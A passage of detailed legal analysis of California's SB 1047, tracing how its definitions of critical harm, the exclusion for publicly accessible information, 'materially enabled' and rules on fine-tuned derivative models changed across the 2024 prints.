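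Without the addition, the item would have been limited to instructions. Read strictly, it would have covered a model that told a hacker how to disable a power grid but not a model that disabled the grid itself. The item on crimes by a model might have covered the second case, but only if the model acted with little human supervision.

No one appears to have given a reason for requiring precise instructions. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, goes through the August changes one by one. It explains the changes to penalties, audits and fine-tuning but does not mention the cyberattack item, the $500 million or the catch-all.

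The requirement would have excluded general help, such as a lesson on how power companies protect their networks. It is less clear whether it would have covered malicious software or help with only one stage of an attack. Code is a very precise set of instructions for a machine, but a developer could have argued that the bill meant directions for a person to follow. A model that finds a weakness and leaves the hacker to work out how to use it has given valuable information, but perhaps not instructions for "conducting" an attack.

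The weapons clause has no similar condition. Suppose someone trying to make a nerve agent asks a model why the last batch failed, and the answer fixes the problem. The model may have enabled the weapon even though it did not supply a recipe. If a developer had argued that only full instructions counted, the state could have replied that the Legislature wrote that condition into the cyberattack item but not into the weapons clause.

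### The catch-all

The final item on the list, "other threats to public safety and security", gained the word "grave" by 5 June, and the privacy committee then replaced "threats" with "harms".

Adding "grave" changed little, since anything as severe as a mass-casualty attack is grave. The change from "threats" to "harms" may have mattered more. A stockpile of nerve agent is a serious threat to public safety even if nobody has used it. Under the February wording, the state could have argued that the clause covered helping to build the stockpile, although the sentence introducing the list already called everything on it a harm. After June that argument was much weaker, because an unused stockpile has not harmed anyone.

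The staff did not explain this change separately either. It fits their decision to organise the whole bill around "critical harm" instead of "hazardous capability", and it may have been only tidying.

The catch-all mattered because the specific items were narrow. Some very destructive events fitted none of them:

- A truck bomb that killed hundreds, since conventional explosives are not CBRN weapons.
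- An engineered virus that escaped from a vaccine laboratory and caused an epidemic, if a court decided that it was not a weapon.
- A CBRN attack that caused enormous damage but no casualties.

Lawyers often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things of the same kind as the listed items. Here the drafters required the other harms to affect public safety and security and to be about as severe as the listed ones. The harms did not have to involve a similar weapon or method. A stock-market fraud that cost investors $500 million might not qualify, because it is hard to see as a matter of public safety.

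Comparable severity is hard to judge because the list measures harm in both casualties and dollars, with no rule for converting one to the other. An explosion that killed 15 people and caused $300 million of damage would not clearly meet either threshold. A court could have added the deaths and damage together or asked whether either was enough alone.

"Comparable" is also looser than "equal". If a cyberattack on a port caused $450 million of damage, the state might have called this comparable to $500 million. The developer would probably have won by replying that the catch-all can't cover attacks that fall just short of a limit in the specific items, because the limit would then have no effect.

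Opponents complained about the bill's breadth in general terms. The Judiciary Committee's staff quoted the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, as saying that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm - and many inconceivable ones". In an August letter, the National Venture Capital Association wrote that the bill sought to prevent models from causing "any kind of foreseeable harm" and relied on "exceedingly ambiguous" standards (NVCA, 2024).

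This is wrong as a description of the list, because most foreseeable harms from AI, such as a defamatory answer or bad medical advice, fall far short of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The association was also criticising old wording, the requirement to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, which the Legislature had started to replace on 5 June.

The comments on *Guide to SB 1047* include a more direct objection to the catch-all, in an exchange about a governor who tries to use the bill against a chatbot's political posts. One commenter was confident that the state or federal supreme court would hold that "the law says what it says", and offered to bet on it. A sceptic replied that judges could easily stretch "Other grave harms to public safety and security" to cover such a case without ignoring the text.

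The first commenter has the better argument in this case, because the sceptic stops quoting just before the requirement of comparable severity. A judge would have had to find that political posts were about as harmful as a nerve agent attack. The argument is weaker for enormous harms that don't resemble the others on the list, such as a blackout caused by faulty software, with no attack and no crime, because the text gives a judge real discretion over them.

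The vagueness of the catch-all for other harms of comparable severity was a more practical problem for testing than for lawsuits. A safety protocol had to include tests for critical harm, and the definition of critical harm included the catch-all. A developer can ask biologists to design a test for help with pathogens, but can't design one for harms the bill didn't specify. A careful company would have listed the worst harms it could think of and tested for those.

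There was a good reason to accept that uncertainty. A closed list written in 2024 could cover only the catastrophes people had thought of by then. The Judiciary Committee's staff reported Wiener's view that the largest future models needed reasonable guardrails because their capabilities were unknown. He was defending the whole bill, but his argument applies especially well to the catch-all.

### A contaminated city centre

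Radiological weapons best show how the measures worked together. Suppose someone scatters radioactive caesium over the centre of a Californian city, using a device they could not have designed without a covered model, and none of the bill's exclusions applies. The police clear the streets in time and nobody is hurt. But the dust gets into concrete and ventilation systems, hundreds of buildings stay shut for years, and cleaning, demolition and lost business cost $5 billion.

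The device is a radiological weapon that someone has made and used, but the weapons clause still does not apply because there are no casualties. People who have lost their homes or jobs do not count as casualties. The state might have argued that exposure would cause cancers years later, but a prompt evacuation keeps doses low, and at low doses it is usually impossible to trace a particular cancer to a particular source.

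The cyberattack item does not apply because this was not a cyberattack. The item on crimes by a model might apply under the enrolled text, but the fit is awkward. It accepts $500 million in damage as an alternative to mass casualties, and the conduct it covers includes "aiding and abetting" a crime that causes property damage. However, it also requires the model to act with limited human oversight. The state would have had a decent case if the bomber gave the model a goal and left it to find suppliers and plan the release by itself. If the bomber only asked questions and read the answers, the developer could have replied that a human was directing every step.

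The state could still have argued under the catch-all that contaminating a city is a grave harm to public safety, that it is not the harm described in the weapons clause, and that $5 billion is ten times the amount the neighbouring items require. It would not have had to show that the harm was as severe as a mass-casualty attack in particular, because the catch-all refers to all the listed harms.

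The developer would have answered that the drafters had dealt with radiological weapons and had chosen to count only casualties. The June amendments strengthened this argument because they added a second measure to both neighbouring items but not to the weapons clause, which suggested that the Legislature had left it out deliberately. The developer could also have pointed out that the Future of Life Institute had asked unsuccessfully for property damage to count. But courts usually give little weight to an outside group's rejected suggestion, because legislators may turn one down for many reasons, including a belief that the bill already covers the point.

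The state probably had the stronger argument. The catch-all is meant for harms that the specific items don't cover, and it would be strange if a hacker's $500 million attack on a power company counted while a $5 billion radiological attack did not. But the point was open to dispute, and the institute's short amendment would have settled it.

The same reasoning could have applied to other attacks that did not cause mass casualties. The 2001 anthrax letters probably did not qualify under the weapons clause, but they might have qualified under the catch-all because the FBI reportedly put their damage at more than $1 billion.

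The uncertainty mattered most for radiological weapons because most attacks with them would cause heavy financial losses but few deaths. However, a strong radioactive source hidden under a train seat for weeks could injure many commuters, and radioactive material in food could also injure many people. A developer that tested for those attacks would already have covered much of the knowledge needed for the device in the city centre, such as how to obtain a source and handle it without dying. But if it tested only for mass casualties, it might not have covered how to spread dust over the widest area.

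SB 53 removed the difficulty by counting either deaths and serious injuries or property damage for all its catastrophic risks, including those involving weapons. Under that law, the contaminated city centre would meet the severity test if at least $1 billion of the $5 billion was damage to property. SB 53 also has no catch-all clause that could cover the truck bomb.

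## Information a weapon-maker could find elsewhere

Every version of SB 1047 compared the help a model gave with the help available elsewhere. This was needed because a nerve agent attack that killed hundreds would easily have been severe enough for the bill, even if the model had told the attackers only what was already in a library book. The comparison was in the sentence introducing the list of harms until 20 June 2024, and after that it was in an exclusion following the list.

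| Print (2024) | Wording of the comparison | Could a rival's dangerous model count as "elsewhere"? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Harm must be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model" | Probably not |
| 5 June | The same, but the covered model must be one "that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption" | No |
| 20 June | No critical harm if the information is "otherwise publicly accessible" | Probably yes |
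| Enrolled text | No critical harm if the information is "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person from sources other than a covered model" or its derivatives | No |

The Legislature also reworded the exclusion on 3 July, between the last two versions in the table.

### The added-difficulty test

The February test was unchanged in the California Legislature's 8 April print. A model had a hazardous capability only if someone could use it to enable a listed harm "in a way that would be significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model.

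To apply this to weapons, a developer would have had to choose a kind of attack, then estimate how far someone could get with the model and how far the same person could get without any covered model. Without one, that person would still have had the internet, libraries, hired experts and any AI model too small for the bill to cover. In 2024 those smaller models included every chatbot in use. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of the computing power needed for the bill to cover them.

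"Difficult" could refer to money, time, skill or the risk of arrest. Difficulty also depended on the attacker, since a model that was no help to a trained chemist might greatly help a first-year student. President Biden's executive order had specified non-experts in its definition, but the bill did not. The state could probably have relied on whichever attacker the model helped most, because the definition covered anything the model could "be used" to do.

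The phrase "in a way" caused another problem, because it left unclear whether the harm itself had to be more difficult to cause without the model, or only the particular method of causing it. Suppose a model taught someone a new method of making a toxin, and an older published method was just as easy. Without the model, the new method would be more difficult, but the harm would not. Comparing the harms makes more sense, because a new method that is no easier than the old one adds little danger.

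The test did not depend on whether information was public. Published research can be hard to find, understand and combine, so a model that turned a hundred obscure papers into a workable plan could have had a hazardous capability. Revealing a secret of little practical use would not have been enough to meet the test.

The definition of hazardous capability also included capabilities that appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to demonstrate them. A model that refused to discuss pathogens could therefore still have a hazardous capability if fine-tuning removed the refusals and the altered model was much more helpful than other sources.

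A developer could have measured how much its model helped by giving one group of volunteers the model and another group only ordinary sources, as some studies of weapons risk do. But nobody can ask volunteers to build a real weapon, so the developer would have had to judge the difficulty of an attack from their performance on safer tasks.

### A second dangerous model

The February wording was also unclear about competitors. If two companies each released a covered model that could coach a novice through making a nerve agent, taking away one model would not make the attack harder, because the attacker could use the other. If "a covered model" meant the particular model under assessment, neither model would therefore have had a hazardous capability, even though together they would have made the attack possible.

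The better reading was that "a covered model" meant any covered model. Under that reading, neither company could have defended itself by pointing out that the other's model gave the same information. But the drafters had not ruled out the first reading.

The California Legislature's 5 June print of the bill changed the baseline to what someone could do without a covered model "that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption". The exemption was for models whose developers could give reasonable assurance that they had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. The new wording therefore excluded a whole class of potentially dangerous models from the comparison.

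Covered models that qualified as safe, and so were exempt, remained part of the comparison. If one of them could already explain a laboratory technique, another company's model added nothing by explaining it too. This helped developers slightly, because on the better reading of the February wording, even safe covered models were excluded.

The change also made the definition circular. Whether a model had a hazardous capability now depended on which models qualified for the exemption, and whether a model qualified depended on whether it had a hazardous capability. Take a single model that can coach a novice:

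- If we assume that it qualifies, it stays in the baseline. Removing the non-exempt models then makes the attack no harder, so the model has no hazardous capability and does qualify.
- If we assume that it does not qualify, it drops out of the baseline. The attack becomes much harder, so the model has a hazardous capability and does not qualify.

The wording allows both answers. A court would surely have chosen the second, because the first would exempt every model. Developers could also avoid the circularity and qualify for the exemption by showing, before training, that the new model would be no more capable than a model outside the bill that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", or than one that was already exempt.

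It is not clear who raised the problem of the second dangerous model. The change was among Wiener's own amendments, but nobody seems to have publicly claimed or explained it. When the privacy committee's staff quoted the test two weeks later, they left out the new words, although their marked-up copy of the bill includes them. By then they were proposing to drop the whole test.

### The robot and the knife

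Staff thought the February test excluded too much. Their example was a robot on a stabbing spree, whose creator "could just as easily have picked up a knife".

This example is weaker than it looks because the item on crimes by a model covered damage done by an AI acting autonomously. A person with a knife causes a different kind of harm, so knives do not make the harm that item covered any easier to cause.

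The staff's concern fits the weapons clause better, because the clause did not depend on who carried out the attack. For example, a model might take control of a chemical plant and deliberately release toxic gas over a town, and a court might accept this as the use of a chemical weapon. If a disgruntled employee could have done the same by hand, the developer could have argued that the bill did not cover the model because the attack was no harder without it, which would have been a strange reason to leave the model out.

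Wiener and the sponsors told staff they had meant the test to exempt only information that people could easily find elsewhere, such as online. The committee wrote an exclusion for that purpose, under which a harm caused or enabled by a model's information would no longer count as critical if that information was "otherwise publicly accessible".

The new exclusion applied only to information. If a model released the gas itself, the harm was no longer excluded just because a person could have done the same. A developer might have argued that all of a model's output is information, including its commands to a machine, but the commands needed to open the valves at one particular plant are unlikely to be publicly accessible.

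When the help consisted of information, the committee's wording was more favorable to developers than the February test. It exempted any public information, no matter how hard it was to find or understand. This went further than the stated intent, which was to exempt information that people could find easily.

The change could also have shifted the burden of proof. The added-difficulty test was part of the definition of a hazardous capability, so the state would probably have had to show that the model made an attack easier. A party that relies on an exception often has to prove that it applies, so a developer might have had to show that the information was public, though the bill did not settle the point.

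Wiener accepted the committee's amendments at the hearing on 18 June, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). The chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said the definition of critical harm had not been in dispute, and that "nobody, as far as I've been told directly", objected to its treatment of CBRN weapons or the $500 million figure. This was true only of the kinds of harm listed, since her staff had just rewritten the rule for when a model's help with those harms counted.

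An opposition witness from a San Diego weather forecasting company told the committee that a forecast that helps land managers prevent forest fires could also help an arsonist pick the driest day. The committee's exclusion partly addressed this worry, because a forecast that anyone could get from a public weather service would not count. A much better forecast that nobody else published could still have counted if it had helped cause a serious enough disaster. The witness admitted that the bill would not cover the company's current model.

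### The committee's doubts about its own wording

The committee's staff called their solution "imperfect" for two reasons. One was that advanced AI would end up "effectively inheriting various protections afforded to the internet under Section 230". Section 230 is part of a 1996 federal law that generally stops people from suing a website over what its users post.

Under that law, a forum is usually safe from lawsuits if a user posts instructions for making a toxin. The June exclusion would have given an AI developer similar protection from SB 1047 when its model repeated the instructions. But unlike a forum, which only hosts what somebody else wrote, a model composes its own answer and may correct or clarify the original.

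The exclusion is only partly comparable to Section 230. Section 230 blocks many lawsuits altogether, while the exclusion affected only a developer's duties under SB 1047. The bill left other law in place, so victims could still have sued the developer for negligence.

The staff also worried that some of the information online might have come from another advanced AI. One company could release a dangerous model, its users could post its answers online, and the next company could then treat those answers as public.

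The June wording was even looser, because a chatbot that anyone can use is arguably a public source. A company might not have needed to wait for users to post the chatbot's answers. The 5 June amendment had stopped companies from citing each other's dangerous models, but the committee's version allowed it again two weeks later.

Wiener promised to keep working with the committee on the exclusion. In its list of promises, the analysis describes the goal as a "narrow exemption" relating to models' ability to produce information.

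### The July and August wordings

The Legislature reworded the exclusion in July and again in August. Unlike the June version, the enrolled text requires the information to be "reasonably" accessible, available to an "ordinary person," and obtainable from a source other than a covered model or a derivative of one.

The limit on sources probably dates from 3 July, when the staff's doubt about AI-made information was still recent. The phrase "ordinary person" was probably added in August. Calvin's overview of the amendments announced on 15 August includes an entry called "Clarifying exceptions for critical harms caused with publicly accessible information". LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists prints dated 19 and 22 August, and either could have introduced the change.

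Of the published objections, only the committee's clearly match any of these changes. *Guide to SB 1047* credits Anthropic with many of the August amendments, but not this one.

The guide lists "Harms that could have been caused by publicly available information are exempt" among the August changes, although that exemption had been in the bill since June. Most of the August amendments made the bill easier on developers, but the amendment to this exemption made it harder to use.

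The word "reasonably" mattered for documents that were technically public but that almost nobody could find, such as a scanned report on weapons research stored on an obscure server that search engines do not index. A developer could have argued under the June wording that such a report was publicly accessible, but under the enrolled text the state could have replied that nobody could reasonably have been expected to find it.

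Under the limit on sources, developers could no longer use the excuse that a rival's covered model gave the same answer. The limit was less clear about the example that had worried the committee, in which someone copies a covered model's answer onto a web page. The page is literally a source other than a covered model. The state could have argued that the model was still the true source of the information, but the bill did not specify how far back to trace it.

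The exclusion also did not specify when the information had to be public. A developer assessing its model before release could consider only what was public at that point, but after an attack, a court might have considered what was public on the day the model helped the attacker. The later date would have favoured the developer if users had posted the model's answers online in the meantime.

AI models below the bill's thresholds still counted as other sources. *Guide to SB 1047* noted in August 2024 that the sources outside the bill included "everything that exists today". As cheaper models improved, they would have provided more information, and the exclusion would have covered more of what the expensive models could provide.

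There is a reasonable case for excusing developers when anyone can get the same help from a model that was cheaper to train, since keeping it out of an expensive model does little to stop an attack. But the bill placed no duty on the developers of cheap models to prevent the harm. If a model that cost $90 million to train gave dangerous advice about pathogens, the developers of larger models could have cited that advice to excuse the same advice from their own.

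The definition of a covered model did not depend on where its developer was based. A large enough foreign model would therefore have been covered, even if its developer did no business in California and the state could not enforce the bill against it. Its answers would not have counted as available elsewhere, so a Californian company might have had to withhold help that attackers could get from a foreign model.

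Read literally, the August definition of a derivative can exclude a copy that someone has cheaply fine-tuned to remove its safeguards, apparently because of a drafting slip. The copy's answers could then have counted as coming from another source, so the original developer could have used such a copy of its own model to show that the information was available elsewhere. A court would probably have tried hard to avoid that result.

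### The dispute over "ordinary person"

The bill did not define "ordinary person". The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which is favourable to the bill, took the exclusion to mean that the bill was concerned only with "marginal risks", not "bioweapon cookbooks that are easily googleable".

In a 2024 online debate, a critic disputed claims that the bill exempted public information. The critic argued that the ordinary person in negligence law knows simple things, such as that ice makes roads slippery, but not much about technical subjects. A developer could therefore be liable when its model repeated public information that such a person would not know, including a great deal of basic biology and computing.

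A supporter replied that the exclusion depended on what information people could access, not on what they already knew. Smaller AI models can find and explain published research for anyone who asks, so the supporter thought almost all existing knowledge was accessible. On this view, a covered model's information would have counted only if the model had done something close to original intellectual work.

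The supporter was right that the phrase "accessible by an ordinary person" does not mean "known to an ordinary person". However, "accessible" can mean either easy to obtain or easy to understand. Few people can understand a virology paper, even one that anyone can download for free.

"Publicly accessible" normally has the first meaning, and it probably did here. On that reading, the words "ordinary person" would still have ruled out material that only specialists can obtain, for example through a university subscription or a professional network.

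Another participant in the debate was less sure that the exclusion would settle such cases. If someone couldn't use a published paper because of its technical language, and the model explained that language, the model might have contributed to the harm. The participant thought a court would then have to ask whether the attack would have happened anyway, perhaps because the attacker could easily have hired an unscrupulous expert.

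The supporter's broader claim depended on how well smaller models worked. A small model gives an ordinary person access to information about a pathogen if it answers correctly, but not if it refuses to discuss the pathogen or makes serious mistakes about it. So two people could agree on what the exclusion meant and still disagree about how much information it excluded.

The critic also thought the bill was unfair to AI. Suppose a gifted teacher posts videos about bioengineering, thousands of students learn from them, and one viewer uses the knowledge to kill people. The teacher would not normally be liable, the critic said, but the developer of an AI that explained things equally well might be.

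The supporter answered that a model is more like a private tutor than a maker of videos. If a tutor had personally helped a killer at each step, people would want to know whether the tutor was part of the plot. The supporter added that untrained people do not seem to carry out large CBRN attacks after learning from videos.

The comparison with a tutor is convincing for personal coaching but less so for general explanations, where a model does much the same job as a video. The exclusion would often have protected the developer in those cases. If the teacher's videos were online and clear, an ordinary person could already get the information from them.

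One participant suggested making potentially dangerous science so widely available and so clear that any ordinary person could understand it. The exclusion gave companies a small incentive to do this, because material a company published on its own website would count as another source. But a company that published dangerous instructions to protect itself from SB 1047 would have exposed itself to other lawsuits.

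### Three kinds of help

The hypothetical cases in the table below show how the wordings differ in practice. In each case, a person with no scientific training uses a covered model to plan a CBRN attack that would cause mass casualties. No smaller model outside the bill could have given the same help, and the attack would meet the bill's other conditions.

| Help from the model | 7 February | 5 June | 20 June | Enrolled text |
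|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact from a standard textbook | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
| A plan assembled from scattered papers | Counts if it would be much harder to assemble without the model | Same, unless an exempt model could assemble it | Probably does not count | Probably counts |
| Step-by-step troubleshooting | Counts if the attacker would otherwise probably have stayed stuck | Same, unless an exempt model could help | Counts, unless a rival's public model gives the same help | Counts |

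A fact in a textbook is easy to classify as available elsewhere, because anyone can buy or borrow the book. The main complication is that an attacker might not know which of the many facts in the book matters. If the model identifies the right one, its most valuable contribution is that selection, which the book might not provide.

The wordings differ most in the case of the scattered papers. The February test depended on how hard it would be for the attacker to find, understand and combine the papers. For a novice, that could easily have been the hardest part of planning the attack.

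After 20 June, the developer could have argued that every statement in the plan was already public. The state could have replied that nobody had published the plan itself, including which papers to use and how to combine them. The developer probably had the better argument, because the exclusion did not require the information to be in one place or in a similar form.

The August wording strengthened the state's reply, because an ordinary person might be able to open each paper but have no reasonable way of knowing which ones to look for. The developer could still have argued that access to each paper was enough.

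In troubleshooting, the model works out why something the attacker tried has failed. The answer depends on what the attacker did, so it is unlikely to be public. An ordinary person could not have looked up the diagnosis, though the developer might have said that it followed from general principles in published work.

A long conversation could contain both public and nonpublic information. If nine of the model's answers were in textbooks and the tenth solved the problem that had stopped the attacker, the exclusion would not have protected the developer, because it covered only harms that came from public information. The state could have based its case on the tenth answer.

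The 20 June version of the clause covered the least information about weapons. It excluded all public information, however hard to find or use, and probably let companies point to information available from each other's models. The 3 July version probably covered slightly more, if it was the first to stop companies from doing this. The enrolled version covered more still, because it excluded public information only if ordinary people could reasonably get it.

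The February test covered the most in the case of the scattered papers, but it was narrower in two others. It excluded non-public information that made an attack only slightly easier, which the June exclusion left covered. The August version excluded some of this minor help by requiring that a model "materially" enable the harm. The February test was also the narrowest when a model itself carried out an attack that a person could easily have carried out in the same way.

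Wiener's 2025 bill, SB 53, worded the exclusion differently. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* describes an exclusion for information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model trained on a wide range of data, so developers could not cite any such model, cheap or expensive, as the other source. The wording also made the case of the scattered papers much clearer, since separate papers are not substantially similar to a finished plan.

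## What counted as enabling a weapon

People would have carried out most of the attacks that the weapons clause covered, with a model only helping. The bill therefore had to define the link between the model's help and the attack. The wording of that link changed twice:

| Print (2024) | Link between the model and the harm |
|---|---|
| 7 February to 5 June | "the capability of a covered model to be used to enable" a listed harm |
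| 20 June and 3 July | A listed harm "caused or enabled by a covered model or covered model derivative" |
| Enrolled text | A listed harm "caused or materially enabled by" either of them |

Under the early wording, a model could have a hazardous capability from the day its training ended, even if nobody ever used it. The later wordings referred instead to a critical harm, an event that happens only when people get hurt or, for some items, when the damage is large enough.

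The June version also added the word "caused", which clearly covers a model that carries out an attack itself. The phrase "to be used" had suggested a human user, although one duty in the California Legislature's 5 June print mentioned that "the covered model itself" might use its capabilities.

### From hazardous capability to critical harm

Staff of the Assembly privacy committee presented the June change as a simplification. They wrote that the bill had "alternated between the terms" hazardous capability and critical harm. They described their new version as still about a model's "capability to cause or enable various critical harms", so they do not seem to have thought they were changing the bill's subject.

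Another of their amendments removed the limited duty exemption, which let developers of models without a hazardous capability avoid most of the bill. The exemption was the main reason for asking whether a model had such a capability. Staff found it confusing that developers had to judge this before the model existed. They also thought it made little sense to exempt some models from a bill that treated all very large models as inherently risky.

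A developer could take the precautions the bill required, train a model without the exemption, then test the finished model and claim the exemption afterwards. The California Chamber of Commerce had therefore overstated the problem when it complained that the exemption put developers in a "perpetual catch-22" in which they needed to train a model to find out whether they were allowed to train it.

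The risk a model poses depends not only on its capability but also on who can use it and what safeguards are in place. Suppose two companies train models that are equally capable of helping someone make a nerve agent. One company sells access through a website, where it checks customers' identities and blocks dangerous questions. The other lets anyone download the weights. The second model poses a much greater risk.

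Before June, neither company could have claimed the exemption, but either could still have released its model if no unreasonable risk remained that somebody would use the capability to cause a critical harm. The old bill had a capability test followed by a risk test, and the new one had only the risk test. This changed less for developers of dangerous models than the new wording suggests. Developers of harmless models were affected more because they lost their exemption.

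The difference is clearer in the rules on reporting incidents. Under the 5 June version of the bill, "unauthorized use of the hazardous capability" of a model was enough by itself to require a report. If a student had tricked a model into explaining how to make a nerve agent, then deleted the answer, the developer would have had to report the incident. From the 20 June version on, the developer would have had to report it only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

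Capability is also easier to measure. In July, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety told legislators about a test he had helped create, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which uses multiple-choice questions to measure a model's dangerous knowledge (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary*, 2024). At the June hearing, Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that testing for the bill's hazardous capabilities took less than ten weeks and, according to CalMatters, cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and several million.

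Developers can't use capability tests to find out how many people want to make a nerve agent or whether one of them will get past the safeguards. But they would have needed the tests, because they can't judge the risk without knowing what a model can do. The enrolled text still required developers to assess whether a model was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling" a critical harm.

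A small change in August moved the bill further from judging models by their capability. The bill had banned releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it "can cause or enable" a critical harm, and the enrolled text changed "can" to "will". The change could have mattered for a model that was certainly able to coach a novice through making a weapon but had very good safeguards. The state could have argued under the earlier wording that the model's ability was enough to ban its release, while the developer could have answered under the final wording that harm was unlikely to follow.

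### The word "materially"

The word "materially" probably entered the definition on 19 August. The law firm Foley & Lardner described the 3 July text as banning the release of models that could "cause or enable" critical harm. Calvin's overview of the amendments announced on 15 August has an entry headed "Only harms caused or materially enabled by a developer are in scope". LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) lists only two later amended versions, dated 19 and 22 August.

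Nobody seems to have publicly claimed credit for the word "materially." Calvin attributed the August amendments as a whole to conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers. The entry on "materially" is about people who modify a model after its release, which was the open-source developers' main worry, so they are the most likely source, though this is only an inference. Press reports credited Anthropic with the August amendments in general, but that does not show that it asked for this one.

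Calvin considered a case in which someone turns a safe model into a very dangerous one. If that person could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, and the developer's model was no help, ordinary tort law (the law on compensation for injuries) would not hold the developer responsible. Calvin wrote that the amendment made clear the bill was not meant to override this rule.

Adding "materially" probably also restored a minimum amount of help that a model had to give. The committee had removed the earlier minimum in June, when it dropped the requirement that an attack be "significantly more difficult" without a covered model. After that, "enabled" could have covered a model that translated the label on a bottle of chemicals or helped the attackers rent a van. The exclusion for public information would have removed many such cases, but not all. "Materially" was a vaguer standard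 than the one the committee had dropped.

The bill did not define "materially." California courts usually ask whether someone's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing an injury, meaning more than a remote or trivial one, and they might have read "materially" in a similar way. Working out why a batch of nerve agent had failed would almost certainly have counted as material help, but correcting the spelling in an attacker's email to a supplier would not have.

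The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would in practice ask whether the developer's act was a "but-for cause" of the harm, meaning the harm would not have happened without it. That test can give a different answer from asking whether the developer's help was material. Suppose a trained chemist could have made a nerve agent alone in six months, and a model cut the time to one month. The developer could have argued that the attack would have happened anyway. The state could have replied that saving five months is material help, and that the police might have caught the chemist in that time.

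The August amendments left "materially" out of one provision. The enrolled text still required developers to test whether a model posed an unreasonable risk of "causing or enabling" a critical harm. The omission would have made little difference, because the definition of critical harm already contained the word.

### Dangers that appear only after fine-tuning

The 5 June version of SB 1047 still had a second sentence in its definition of hazardous capability that counted capabilities that appeared only after outside experts had modified a model to demonstrate them.

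The sentence dealt with a weakness in how developers make models safe. A company can train a model to refuse questions about pathogens, but the knowledge usually stays in the weights, and someone with the weights can remove the refusals with further training.

The committee deleted the sentence on 20 June. Staff did not explain the deletion separately, but the sentence defined a term they were removing, so they had to delete or rewrite it.

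The testing rules kept part of this idea. The enrolled text required the developer's protocol to describe "how the testing procedure assesses the risks associated with post-training modifications". It defined those modifications to include fine-tuning, removing safeguards, giving the model tools or data, and combining it with other software. They counted no matter who made them, including criminals. The tests also had to address the possibility that someone would use the model to modify other models or build new ones.

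But the experts' results were no longer conclusive. Suppose specialists spent two months fine-tuning a model until it could guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus. Before June, that demonstration would have shown a hazardous capability if the help met the added-difficulty test. After June, it would only have been evidence of risk, and the developer could have answered that few criminals had the specialists' skills or that nobody outside the company could access the weights.

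A company that published its weights could not have given the second answer, and the first would have been weak because a single skilled person could make a dangerous copy and post it online for everyone else.

### Responsibility for modified copies

The definition of critical harm covered harm from a covered model derivative as well as from the model itself, so the scope of "covered model derivative" determined which changes by other people a developer had to account for.

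In the 5 June version of the bill, a modified copy stopped being a derivative once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the computing power used to train the original. The committee replaced the percentage with a fixed limit of 3 × 10^25 operations. This raised the limit slightly, from 2.5 × 10^25, for a model just large enough for the bill to cover. For a model ten times larger, it cut the limit by almost 90%, so the original developer's responsibility would have ended after much less fine-tuning.

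The committee also closed a loophole. The earlier text exempted derivative models from most of its requirements without specifying that someone else had to own them. Staff pointed out that a developer could have trained a model, copied it onto other hardware and claimed that the copy was exempt.

Staff doubted whether developers could really answer for everything below the new limit. A developer would have had to guarantee its model's safety against fine-tuning that used nearly a third as much computing power as the original training, and they wrote that "It is not clear that this is possible". They compared two figures:

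- Leaked specifications, which staff thought were roughly right, suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads).
- OpenAI's guidance suggested that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens.

The second figure is about one 65-millionth of the first, so an outsider could change a model's behaviour with a tiny fraction of the fine-tuning that would have made the outsider responsible for the model. Such a change is not necessarily dangerous. Teaching a model new virology would take far more than 100 examples, but removing its refusals might not.

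The committee kept the limit but made it adjustable. After the Legislature added the $10 million minimum in August, anyone who spent less than that on fine-tuning had no duties under the bill. Calvin explained that each person had to reach the whole threshold alone, so earlier fine-tuning by others would not make them responsible.

The $10 million minimum also ended up in the definition of a derivative, apparently by mistake, and readers coped with this in different ways:

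- Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024) repeated the wording as it stood, with fine-tuning of no more than 3 × 10^25 operations that cost more than $10 million.
- Inside Global Tech changed "not exceeding" to "at least", which made a fine-tuned derivative the same thing as a new covered model.
- The *Section-By-Section Summary* left out the figures and described a derivative as any copy or modified version.

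The drafters probably intended the summary's version. The literal definition covers very little. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million, and only fine-tuning that cost between $10 million and $30 million would have produced a derivative. If the price of computing fell to less than a third of that level, no fine-tuning at the normal price could have met both conditions.

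### The objection from open-model developers

Trade groups and supporters of open models argued that a developer should not be liable for what other people do with its model. The Chamber of Commerce wrote to the privacy committee that developers might be liable for "downstream uses over which they have no control", which would discourage them from publishing their models. The Chamber wanted the user who meant to do harm to be liable instead.

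At the July hearing, the Chamber's Laura Bennett compared the bill to a law that would require engine designers to certify that nobody could ever build an unreasonably dangerous car around their engine, and make them automatically liable if somebody did. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, predicted at the same hearing that the bill would stop Californians from building open models, and that within a year everyone would be using foreign ones, probably Chinese.

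Wiener replied that the bill did not require a guarantee or make developers automatically liable. He accepted the comparison with vehicles, but argued that although a pilot who crashes a plane into a building is responsible, the law still expects the manufacturer to design the plane safely. He also argued that people could already sue the developer of an open model used to do harm, though he had admitted at the June hearing that the law on this was "probably a little unsettled".

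He pointed to two changes made for open-source developers. The developers no longer had to be able to shut down copies that had left their possession, and they stopped being responsible for a copy once someone had fine-tuned it past the threshold.

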